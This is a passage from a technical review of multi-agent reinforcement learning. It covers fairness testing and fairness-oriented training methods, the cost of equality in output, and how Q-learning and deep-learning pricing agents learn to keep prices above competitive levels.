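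FairTest is a genetic search, which repeatedly varies the most promising episodes found so far:

1. It runs the trained team from random starting points and records 7,500 episodes.
2. A classifier predicts how likely each episode is to be fair, and a second score measures how undecided the agents were between their actions. Indecision is useful because a small disturbance can then change what an agent does.
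3. The search keeps the 1,500 episodes with the best combinations of predicted unfairness and indecision.
4. It creates variants of them, either by shifting the agents' positions and speeds partway through and replaying the rest, or by joining parts of two episodes at a point where the team was in a similar situation.
5. It counts a failure only after running the episode and calculating the index from the actual rewards.

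One test consists of three rounds, each with three generations of variants. Wang and Xie tested teams trained by independent Q-learning and by QMIX, which trains the agents centrally. They compared FairTest with random testing and three earlier methods. The strongest of the earlier methods was usually GMT, which generates new starting states. The table gives the average number of failures per test.

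| Task | Training | Random testing | GMT | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Independent | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Navigation | QMIX | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging | Independent | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Foraging | QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Pursuit | Independent | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |
| Pursuit | QMIX | 433 | 273 | 1,931 |

FairTest found the most failures in every case, mainly because it selects which episodes to develop further. Without this selection, it found only 1,046 failures in the pursuit task with independent learners.

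The size of FairTest's lead is less certain. Wang and Xie give every method a budget of 18,000 episodes, but FairTest found more than 18,000 failures in the foraging task, and its three sets of 7,500 starting episodes alone total 22,500. Some of FairTest's runs evidently don't count toward the budget, which may explain part of its lead.

The random tests give a better estimate of how often trained teams are unfair when no one is searching for failures. Assuming each test used the full budget, about 0.5% of navigation episodes, 2–5% of pursuit episodes and 26% of foraging episodes were failures. These rates depend on the thresholds, which Wang and Xie chose so that failures would be clear but not too common. The foraging agents also had different abilities. Central training halved the failures in the pursuit task but made almost no difference in the other two.

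### Whose returns are they?

Equal returns for software agents may matter only because of the people the agents serve. If one company owns all three pursuers, it hardly matters which of them makes the captures. Wang and Xie argue that an idle robot wastes capacity, overloads the others and lowers the quality of service. These are good reasons for a company to care, but they concern efficiency and customer service rather than fairness to robots.

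When agents act for different people, unfairness to an agent can become unfairness to a person. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that agents and people need not match one to one, since some agents represent individuals and others represent groups or organisations. Suppose one agent serves nine people, another serves one, and each agent earns 9. The agents' returns are equal, but if the nine people share theirs evenly, they get 1 each while the tenth person gets 9, so the Gini coefficient among the people is 0.4. For all ten people to get an equal share of the same total, the first agent would have to earn 16.2 and the second 1.8.

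Zimmer and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the welfare function to users instead of agents. For example, a traffic-light controller has a separate reward for each group of drivers it affects. The usual approach is the special case with one user per agent. The designer has to know who the users are and how each action affects them, which is harder than using the agents' rewards.

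## Training agents to share more evenly

A designer who wants a more even split can change the agents' rewards, the objective the group optimises, the way each learner combines its own interest with the group's, or the rules of the game. Most of these methods assume the designer controls how every agent learns, which is a serious limitation when the agents have different owners.

### Adding inequality to the reward

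In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues gave deep reinforcement learners a reward based on inequity aversion, an idea from economics:

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − a/(n − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(n − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is agent i's ordinary reward, n is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents. The weight a sets the penalty for earning less than others ("envy"), and b sets the penalty for earning more ("guilt").

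In the one-round fishing game, an agent that grabs while the other holds back gets 5 − 5b. Holding back together earns each agent 3, so guilt deters grabbing only if b is at least 0.4. Above that value, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which both holding back (3/3) and both grabbing (1/1) are equilibria. Envy makes holding back riskier, because an agent that does so alone gets −5a instead of 0. Agents that start at random are then more likely to end up at 1/1.

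Hughes and colleagues set the envy weight a to 5 and the guilt weight b to 0.05, which is far too little guilt to stop agents from grabbing in a single-round game. But their games lasted many steps and agents could fine each other, so envy helped by making it worthwhile to punish an over-harvester.

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a different reward in a method called FEN:

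r̂ᵢ = (ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

In this formula, uᵢ is agent i's average reward per step so far, ū is the average of uᵢ across the group, c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, and ε is a small constant. The numerator rises with the group's output. The denominator grows as an agent moves above or below the group average, which lowers the result. If four agents keep a shared server busy all the time, so that ū/c is 0.25, and ε is 0.1, then an agent at the average gets 2.5, one 20% above or below it gets 0.83, and one with twice the average gets 0.23.

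Both rewards depend on the past. Hughes and colleagues compare smoothed totals of recent rewards, since otherwise every apple would count as inequality when someone ate it. But a Markov game requires rewards to depend only on the current state and actions. Suppose a FEN agent is next to the free server and has averaged 0.10 per step in a group that averages 0.25. Using the server brings it closer to the group's average, but if it had averaged 0.40, using the server would take it further away. The best action differs although the agent's surroundings are identical, so no single entry Q(s, a) can be right in both cases.

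Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that inequity aversion and FEN break the Markov property. Adding the running averages and the elapsed time to the state would restore it, but the agents would have many more states to learn about.

FEN works around the problem with a hierarchy. Every 25 or 50 steps, a controller trained on the fair-efficient reward picks one of four sub-policies. One maximises the agent's ordinary reward. The other three get a reward for behaving in ways the controller can tell apart, which gives the controller several ways to leave resources to other agents.

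Jiang and Lu tested FEN on three tasks. In job scheduling, four agents share one server. In the "Matthew effect" task, ten agents modelled on Pac-Man eat ghosts, and each ghost makes the eater larger and faster, which gives early winners a growing advantage. In the manufacturing task, five agents make different parts of one product. The last column of the table gives the share of server time, ghosts or parts that the worst-off agent obtained.

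| Task | Reward | Group output | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Own | 96% of server time | 1.57 | 0% |
| | Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 4% |
| | FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 18% |
| Matthew effect | Own | 791 ghosts | 0.86 | 1 |
| | Inequity aversion | 702 | 0.80 | 2 |
| | FEN | 830 | 0.06 | 79 |
| Manufacturing | Own | 19 products | 0.38 | 19 |
| | Inequity aversion | 19 | 0.27 | 19 |
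| | FEN | 48 | 0.10 | 48 |

The manufacturing result is less surprising given that each product needs one part from every agent. Output therefore equals the worst-off agent's production, so the measure of efficiency already rewards equality. The hierarchy was essential in all three tasks. Without it, the same reward led to similar equality in the Matthew effect task, but the agents caught only 251 ghosts.

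FEN has also done much worse in other researchers' experiments. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues ran it on job scheduling and got a coefficient of variation of 1.04, with the worst-off agent receiving 3% of server time. Zimmer and colleagues found that FEN failed to converge on a traffic-light task. They point out that FEN assumes all agents have equal access to resources, which is untrue of intersections with different amounts of traffic.

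### Optimising a welfare function directly

A designer can avoid history-dependent rewards by leaving each reward alone and applying a welfare function to the expected returns. If W is the welfare function and Vⱼ is agent j's expected return, the gradient for a policy parameter θ is

∂W/∂θ = Σⱼ (∂W/∂Vⱼ)(∂Vⱼ/∂θ)

The first factor is the weight on agent j's return, and the second is the ordinary policy gradient for that return. Generalised Gini welfare sets the weight by rank. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 from the lowest return to the highest, and the returns are (25, 6, 5), the agent with 5 gets four times the weight of the agent with 25.

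SOTO, the method that Zimmer and colleagues built on this idea, gives each agent two connected networks. The first learns to maximise the agent's own return, and the second learns to maximise welfare, using inputs that include the first network's suggested action probabilities and estimates of the neighbours' returns. Agents mostly use the first network early in training and stop using it directly halfway through. This order makes sense because an agent can't share resources that it hasn't learned to collect.

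In the Matthew effect task, SOTO produced more efficient and more equal outcomes than an ordinary network trained on the same welfare objective. In a simulated grid of nine intersections, each agent controls one set of traffic lights and tries to reduce waiting. Selfish agents did worse overall than lights on a fixed cycle, while SOTO with generalised Gini welfare had the lowest total waiting time. SOTO could not use alpha-fairness there because the formula needs positive returns and the rewards were negative.

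Xu and colleagues apply alpha-fairness to trust-region learning, which limits how far a policy can move in one policy-gradient update. The limit matters because the agents estimated the value of their actions under the old policies, and those estimates become unreliable if the policies change too much. Each agent's update follows a "fair advantage".

A_F = Σⱼ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α

where Aⱼ is the advantage of the joint action for agent j and ν is a small positive constant. The weight comes from the slope of the alpha-fair function, which is x^(−α). If α is 1 and ν is negligible, an agent with a return of 5 has a weight of 1/5 and one with 25 has a weight of 1/25, so the poorer agent counts five times as much. A small change that gains it 1 is worthwhile if it costs the richer agent less than 5. The ratio is about 2.2 at α = 0.5 and 11.2 at α = 1.5.

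The agents update one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes made by those before it. Xu and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, the shared welfare score never falls between rounds and eventually converges. The proof assumes positive rewards, a finite number of states and agents that see the whole state. Two practical algorithms, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, approximate this procedure. HATRPO restricts the policy change explicitly, while HAPPO uses PPO's clipping rule, which needs less computation.

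Xu and colleagues tested the two algorithms on Common Harvest, a version of the apple-harvesting game, and on Cleanup, where apples grow only if agents keep a river clean but cleaning earns no reward. They compared the algorithms with the ordinary versions, which maximise the sum of returns, and with Fair MAPPO, an earlier method of theirs that has no convergence proof.

In Common Harvest, the fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than the ordinary ones and had lower Gini coefficients. Fair MAPPO matched α-fair HATRPO on both measures. It collected more apples than α-fair HAPPO but shared them less evenly. In Cleanup, the fair algorithms again shared more evenly than the ordinary ones but barely raised the total, and Fair MAPPO seemed better than both α-fair algorithms. These results appear only as learning curves. The shaded bands show variation within a stretch of training rather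 than across separate runs, so the small differences may not be reliable.

Higher values of α generally made outcomes more equal, but α-fair HAPPO became unstable in Cleanup at α = 1.5. At high α, the agents that do well get almost no weight, so the whole group's learning depends on the agent that does worst. If that agent fails to explore, the others get a poor learning signal too.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu and colleagues tested Fair MAPPO by training seven agents on Cleanup. With the sum of returns as the objective, the group collected about 40 apples per episode and had a Gini coefficient near 0.8, because only two agents learned to harvest. With the sum of the logarithms of returns, which is alpha-fairness at α = 1, the group collected about 120 apples and shared them much more evenly.

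The agents trained on the sum must have failed to find their own optimum, because no policy can have a higher total than the one that maximises it. The fair objective helped by making learning easier. Xu and colleagues argue that the sum is harder to learn from because it gives each agent credit for apples it had nothing to do with, so the agent's reward is a poor measure of its own actions. The fair objective gives less weight to the successful harvesters' rewards. But the apples regrew fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on them, and the comparison might come out differently under real scarcity.

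### Setting a minimum level of fairness

A welfare function never tells the designer how equal the result will be. An alternative is to maximise the team's reward subject to a fairness constraint. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, require Jain's index J, calculated from the number of tasks each agent completes, to reach a threshold τ. The agents learn from the reward

r − λ(τ − J)

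and the algorithm keeps adjusting the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(τ − J))

Here η is a small step size. While the workload is too uneven, λ rises, which increases the team's penalty for unfairness. Once J exceeds τ, λ falls. The designer chooses the fairness level directly instead of guessing the right penalty.

Ekpo and colleagues tested this on a simulated hospital team of three agents with different skills that must fetch equipment and resuscitate a patient. All the agents share one reward, so the inequality is in workload, not returns. The baselines are QMIX alone and QMIX with a fixed penalty.

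| Method | Task success | Jain's index | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 83% | 0.33 | 0 |
| QMIX, fixed penalty | 90% | 0.47 | 30 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 | 5.6 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 | 7.4 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 | 20 |

Three agents score an index of 0.33 when one of them does all the counted work. The strictest constraint nearly equalised the workload, and the team still succeeded slightly more often than without a constraint. However, λ was at its maximum permitted value of 20, so the algorithm was still enforcing the constraint as strongly as it could.

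The claim that the constraint works reliably is harder to accept. Ekpo and colleagues report that at least 99% of test episodes met the threshold in every version. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average would be at least about 0.74, but the reported average is 0.67. The figures for τ = 0.65 conflict in the same way. The percentages and the averages must come from different measurements or episodes, and a designer who needs a guaranteed level of fairness would need to know which to trust.

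Nguyen and colleagues use a similar multiplier but constrain a new measure, the minimum reallocation of excess (MRE). They are concerned that indices such as Gini don't show which agents have too much or too little. Their measure allows each outcome xᵢ to differ from the mean x̄ by a tolerated fraction τ, and counts only the excess beyond that:

eᵢ = max(|xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄, 0)

MRE = ½ Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē|

where ē is the average excess. They add the constraint to existing algorithms by subtracting a penalty from the advantage of each agent outside the tolerated band. The table gives their job-scheduling results before and after this change, averaged over 100 runs. COMA and WQMIX are standard algorithms for training cooperative teams centrally.

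| Algorithm | Server use | Worst-off agent's share of time | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 98% → 95% | 0% → 3% | 1.43 → 0.99 |
| FEN | 93% → 94% | 3% → 5% | 1.04 → 0.81 |
| WQMIX | 35% → 78% | 6% → 3% | 0.22 → 0.98 |

The constraint made COMA and FEN more equal with almost no loss of output. The results were still far from equal, since an even split would give each agent about 24% of the time. Without the constraint, WQMIX had looked fair mainly because its agents left the server idle most of the time.

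MRE also has a serious flaw, because it can rise when earnings become more equal. If four agents earn (20, 20, 0, 0), each is exactly 10 from the mean, so they all have the same excess and MRE is 0. Moving 10 from the second agent to the third gives (20, 10, 10, 0), which is more equal, but MRE rises to 9 with a tolerance of 10%. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' claim that such transfers always lower the measure. They suggest separating agents above the mean from those below it, which would be a sensible fix. Without that change, the coefficient of variation and the worst-off agent's share are better evidence that their method works.

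### Reconciling two gradients

Each agent could instead keep two objectives, its own return and the group's average return, and modify their gradients only when they conflict. The FCGrad method in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) does this. At each update, an agent calculates the gradient of its own return and the gradient of the average return. If their dot product is zero or positive, the agent follows a weighted sum of the two. If it is negative, the agent takes the gradient of whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other return.

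Suppose g = (1, 0) and h = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. If the agent is earning less than the average, it moves in the direction

g − (g·h / h·h) h = (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (0.8, 0.4)

This step raises the agent's own return. For small steps, it leaves the average unchanged because its dot product with h is 0. An agent earning more than the average would instead take a step that raises the average without reducing its own return.

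Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad on Cleanup and Harvest with four agents, two of which always started close to the apples. They also used an unfair Coin Game in which 15 of the 16 coins belong to the green agent. The table gives Gini coefficients, averaged over four runs.

| Agents learn from | Unfair Coin Game | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group average | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
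| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad's average return was about the same as that of agents trained directly on the average return. In Harvest, FCGrad had a higher average return than every baseline. Inequity-averse agents had a slightly lower Gini coefficient in Harvest but collected much less.

Kim and Sycara prove that small updates never lower an agent's own return or the average return, and that the gap between the two shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring, which they acknowledge may not happen in practice. The first guarantee also covers only one agent's update, so when all agents learn at once, one agent's update can still lower another's return.

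The projection can also stop learning entirely. In the one-round fishing game, A has a single parameter p, the probability of holding back. The slope of A's own return is −(q + 1), and the slope of the average return is 1.5 − q. These always have opposite signs, so removing the conflicting part removes the whole step, and neither agent's policy ever changes. Neural networks have many parameters, so some update direction usually remains after the projection, but the example shows that avoiding harm to either objective does not guarantee a good compromise.

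### When equality costs output

In the unfair Coin Game, making the agents' returns equal greatly reduces their total. The total is highest, at 1 point per coin, when each agent collects only its own colour, and green then receives 15/16 of it. Green can even out the returns by letting red take some green coins. Each of these coins gives red 1 point but leaves green 3 points worse off, because green misses the point it would have earned and also incurs a penalty of 2. The returns become equal when red takes 23% of the green coins. Each agent then averages 0.28 points per coin, and the total is 0.56 instead of 1. The price of fairness, meaning the share of the best possible total that the group gives up, is 44%.

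The loss in total reward from sharing more evenly also depends on how much the agents differ in skill. Suppose two fishers share a boat for ten hours and only one can use it at a time. One catches 4 fish an hour and the other catches 1.

| Welfare function | Hours for the better fisher | Catches | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 40 and 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Product | 5 | 20 and 5 | 25 | 37.5% |
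| Minimum | 2 | 8 and 8 | 16 | 60% |

If the weaker fisher landed 3 an hour, the loss in total catch would fall to 12.5% when maximizing the product of the two catches and 14% when maximizing the smaller one. Training the weaker agent can therefore do more for equality than changing the objective, because every later transfer to that agent reduces the total by less.

Making equally skilled agents share more evenly can reduce their performance if the task requires them to specialise. Grupen and colleagues, whose pursuers learned to herd an evader towards one teammate, proposed symmetric (equivariant) policies to prevent such unequal outcomes. If two pursuers swap places, a symmetric policy makes them swap actions as well, so no agent can keep one role permanently. They prove that this equalises the agents' expected rewards, and also offer a softer version that penalises departures from symmetry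 instead of ruling them out. Fast pursuers lost almost nothing under strict symmetry, since any of them could make the capture. Slower pursuers depended more on fixed roles, so they lost more captures. The softer version recovers some of those captures but shares rewards less evenly.

Fair-PPO, which La Malfa and colleagues developed for their berry game with slow and fast agents, penalises gaps between groups rather than between individuals. One part of the penalty is based on the rewards each group has already received, and another on the agents' expected future rewards. Compared with ordinary PPO, it reduced the gaps between groups in the berry game and in a hospital simulation, but total reward fell. This is expected when one group is slower, because changing the objective can't make a slow agent reach more berries.

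These losses are compatible with the gains in Cleanup, the traffic grid and the Matthew effect task. In those three tasks, the baselines fell short of the best possible total, either because selfish agents got in each other's way or because learning had stalled, so a fairer objective could raise the total. Once a group is close to the best possible total, further moves towards equality either leave it about the same or reduce it, and the Coin Game shows how large the reduction can be.

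### Agents that stay selfish

Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy combination their exact algorithm can settle on is a Nash equilibrium with respect to the shared welfare score. No agent can raise that score by changing only its own policy, but an agent may still be able to raise its own return this way, and so may have a reason to deviate.

In the fishing game, 3/3 is an equilibrium if both agents maximise the sum of the logarithms of their returns (with a small ν added), because an agent that grabs a little more often gains 2 for every 3 the other loses. But an owner who retrains one agent on its own reward can still raise that agent's payoff from 3 to 5, much as selfish agents exploited cooperative ones in Duque and colleagues' bargaining game.

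The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for agents that do share the objective. In the team game where X/X earns 10 each, Y/Y earns 2 each and a mismatch earns nothing, Y/Y is perfectly equal and is an equilibrium of the shared score. The proof is still useful to a company that owns all the agents, because it rules out a welfare score that falls during training and a final outcome that one agent alone could improve for the group.

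Agents might not need to adopt the group's objective completely. Xu and colleagues calculate how much weight k an agent must give to the logarithm of the other's payoff before mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium:

k = (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, and S for cooperating alone. The formula needs positive payoffs. Adding 1 to every payoff in the fishing game gives T = 6, R = 4 and S = 1, and the required weight is 0.29. Adding 100 instead raises it to 0.65, although the game is strategically the same. In Cleanup experiments with Fair MAPPO, a weight of 0.7 gave the most apples of the values tested, and full weight on the others gave the fewest. Partial selfishness may therefore help agents learn, but each owner would still prefer its own agent to have a weight of 0.

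Other methods leave the agents selfish and change the game around them. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi train a mediator that only decides who moves first in each round. The agents keep their own rewards and choose their own actions. In their game of choosing between a film and a ballet, taking turns as leader equalises the agents' totals without lowering their combined reward. But the mediator can't prevent the loss in a game where having a leader lowers the combined total, as it does for the two fishers. They would average 13.5 each by taking turns as leader, compared with 16 each if they chose at the same time.

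Formal contracts let agents agree in advance to pay each other if certain things happen. Andreas Haupt and colleagues have studied them with reinforcement learners. Suppose both fishers sign a contract under which anyone who grabs pays the other 2.5. If the other fisher holds back, holding back earns 3 and grabbing earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If the other fisher grabs, holding back earns 2.5 and grabbing earns 1, because the two payments cancel out. A selfish fisher will therefore hold back whatever the other does, and both gain by signing because they earn 3 each instead of 1.

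Such a contract needs someone who can observe the grabbing and enforce the payment, and it doesn't ensure an equal split. If only A can propose the contract, A can add a signing fee of 1.9. B still accepts, because 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 is more than the 1 it would get without a contract, and A ends up with 4.9. A fair result would require a limit on the fee, competing proposals, or a mediator that decides whose turn it is to propose.

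## How pricing agents learn to charge above the competitive level

Two sellers using ordinary Q-learning can learn to keep their prices high at buyers' expense, even without opponent shaping, contracts or a changed reward. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), and most later experiments on learned pricing are variations on it.

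### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In their market, two sellers offer similar products and each sets a price in every period. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller i is

qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

Economists call this logit demand. The products' quality a is 2. The parameter μ, here 1/4, reflects how different the products seem to customers. A small price difference makes more customers switch when μ is smaller. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying from neither seller. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so seller i earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ per period.

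Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reference points for this market. At the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both sellers charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 each. If they set prices together like a monopolist, both charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 each. The demand formula implies that the share of customers who buy nothing then rises from 6% to 27%. The sellers face a social dilemma, because when one charges 1.925, the other earns the most by charging about 1.66, which gives it 0.41 and leaves its rival with 0.20.

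Calvano and colleagues let each seller choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Each seller's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries in its Q-table. The discount factor is 0.95. In period t, a seller picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), so its choices are entirely random at first and almost never random later on. The sellers can't communicate and are given no information about the market in advance.

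The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate α and the exploration setting β, running 1,000 sessions for each. They treated a session as finished when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, but slowly, taking about 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range of settings.

### What the sellers earned

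The usual measure of success is the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per seller after learning, πᴺ is the profit at the Nash equilibrium and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. Across all the settings, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 85%, which means that each seller earned about 0.223 + 0.85 × (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.32 per period.

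Two sellers charging the same price would earn 0.32 at a price of about 1.77, which is only 65% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so the same outcome scores 0.85 as a profit gain but about 0.65 on a collusion index based on prices.

Sellers that choose prices uniformly at random have a profit gain of 40%, because most of the permitted prices are above the Nash price (Frick, 2026, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*). A positive gain alone therefore doesn't show that sellers have learned anything. The 85% result is far above the 40% from random pricing.

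The profit gain also fell where theory predicts it should. At a discount factor of 0.35, which gives little weight to future profits, the gain dropped to 16%. For sellers without memory, the gain was only slightly larger than rounding to the nearest available price would explain. A later replication, *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), found a similar pattern, with an average index of 0.65 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.20 at 0.1.

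The sellers settled into different pricing patterns in different sessions. In the closely examined setting, both ended up charging the same constant price in 28% of sessions and different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two pairs. In about half of all sessions, each seller was playing a best reply to the other, and on average a seller could have gained only 0.2% by switching to a best reply.

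### The price-cut test

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most if its rival did not change its price. Both sellers then followed their learned policies again.

Suppose both sellers are charging 1.78 and earning 0.32. If the first seller cuts its price to about 1.60, it earns 0.355 for one period. In the next period its rival lowers its price by around 13%, to about 1.54, and the first seller charges only slightly more than that. At 1.54 each earns 0.25, so the first seller has already lost more than it gained. Prices usually took five to seven periods to return to their old level. Cutting the price from 1.78 reduced a seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. Across all starting prices, more than 95% of cuts to the most tempting price were unprofitable.

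Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness, and therefore as genuine collusion. They point out that after a small price cut, both prices fall below the cut price in the next period, which a simple return to the earlier level would not explain. They also found that the rival reacted more strongly in settings with higher profit gains.

Other researchers dispute the interpretation, but the pattern is easy to reproduce. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and found an average collusion index of 0.668, equivalent to a profit gain of about 0.86 if both sellers charge the same price. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006.

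### Changing the market

Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time.

| Change | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| Small random changes in demand | 80% |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |

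Some of these declines occurred because the sellers learned less well with a bigger Q-table. With four sellers, the table has over 750,000 entries, and the sellers had no extra time to explore it. With more exploration, three sellers raised their gain from 64% to about 75%. When costs were unequal, the less efficient seller received a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion, so the sellers' total profit was lower than it could have been.

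Collusion also appears when sellers take turns setting prices. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Q-learners in this setting reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. As the number of prices grew, they more often settled into price cycles, which still kept the average price above the competitive level. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* adds random costs to this model. Profits stayed above the competitive level, but collusion became harder as uncertainty increased, and eventually only price wars occurred.

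Airline tickets are a harder case, because seats are limited and worthless after departure. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, gave two airlines a fixed number of seats to sell over 20 periods. In theory, airlines that know which period is last have no reason to collude in it, and therefore none in the period before, and so on back to the first, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. The learners colluded anyway, though less than in the original experiment. On an index based on profits, PPO averaged 0.43 and DQN 0.23. The DQN airlines learned to cut prices shortly before departure, but not from the first period. Collusion was stronger when the selling period was longer and weaker when the airlines had fewer seats.

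Learning agents can also keep bids low in auctions, which reduces the auctioneer's revenue. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders often settled on low bids in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the next-highest bid. In a procurement auction, suppliers compete to offer the lowest price, so the equivalent failure would leave the buyer paying too much.

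Researchers have also reported collusive prices among simulated market makers, the dealers who quote prices for buying and selling a security. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that Q-learning traders with private information about an asset learned to trade less aggressively on it. This kept the market price from revealing the information too quickly and gave all the traders higher profits than competition would. Calvano and colleagues caution that their results don't carry over directly to finance, since supply and demand work differently there and individual traders usually have less market power.

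### Learners that stay competitive

Deng and colleagues compared five learners over 50 runs each, including Q-learning with a table, DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep-learning method that rewards an agent for keeping some randomness in its behaviour. They tested them in the logit market and in a market where the cheaper seller takes all the customers. The table gives the share of runs in which both sellers' final prices were no more than 5% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

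| Learner | Cheaper seller takes all | Logit market |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 0% | 0% |
| DQN | 0% | 38% |
| SAC | 0% | 12% |
| PPO, fixed list of prices | 0% | 40% |
| PPO, any price | 46% | 76% |

The first column may overstate how collusive some learners are. With 15 prices between 0 and 1 and a unit cost of 0, the lowest price above cost is about 0.07. Both sellers charging 0.07 is a Nash equilibrium, because a seller could only undercut by charging 0 and earning nothing, but this price falls outside the 5% band.

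Deng and colleagues also report that almost every run ended in collusion when each seller could serve at most 60% of the market. But they wrongly take the competitive price to be 0. If one seller charges 0 and serves 60% of the market, the other can charge 0.2, sell 0.2 units to the remaining customers, and earn 0.04 instead of nothing. Competition alone would push prices above 0 in this market, so the result isn't evidence of collusion.

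The logit comparison doesn't have this problem, and it shows that prices depend heavily on the choice of learner. PPO's average price there was almost exactly the Nash price. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that DQN and PPO collude less than tabular Q-learning. It suggests that DQN colludes less because it learns from a random sample of old experience instead of reacting to the rival's latest move.

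PPO may not reliably avoid high prices. Frick reports that in nearly the same logit market, PPO reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Deng and colleagues measured prices after 200,000 periods, so the high prices might occur only early in training, but the two studies may also have used different settings. In the airline market, PPO colluded more than DQN.

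Changing how Q-learning works can also prevent collusion. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learners that keep exploring enough show no collusion. Frick describes work by John Asker and colleagues in which sellers used an economic model to estimate what every other price would have earned, and updated all those values in each period. The sellers' prices typically converged to the Nash equilibrium.

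### Sellers that change prices at different times

In most of these experiments, both sellers set new prices at the same moment, which is unusual in retail. Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, trained two deep learners in a logit market with the same gap between competitive and monopoly prices. The price-based collusion index was 0.69 when the sellers changed prices simultaneously and 0.36 when each changed its price at random moments. Adding a delay before a seller could see its rival's new price reduced the index further, to 0.28.

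The fall in the index from 0.69 to 0.36 corresponds to a fall in profit gain from about 0.88 to 0.54, or 39%. The sellers that moved at random moments also made only half as many pricing decisions during training, but this probably isn't the main cause of the fall, because the index was still only 0.40 when Murthy and Pandey doubled the rate. At five price changes per unit of time, training broke down in two of five runs, and prices rose above the monopoly level. With so few runs and only 300 training episodes, the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

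Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, trained tabular Q-learners for far longer, with a million price changes each. They found that the effect of timing depends on what a seller knows about its rival:

- **Nothing.** Sellers without memory can still reach high prices if they explore at a low, constant rate and move together. When both charge low prices, both find the low price less and less rewarding, and they switch to a high price at about the same time. If they move separately, the first to raise its price loses its customers and goes back down, so collusion disappears.
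- **The rival's average price since the seller's own last change.** Collusion needs mostly simultaneous moves. Without them, profits are barely higher than those of sellers that price at random.
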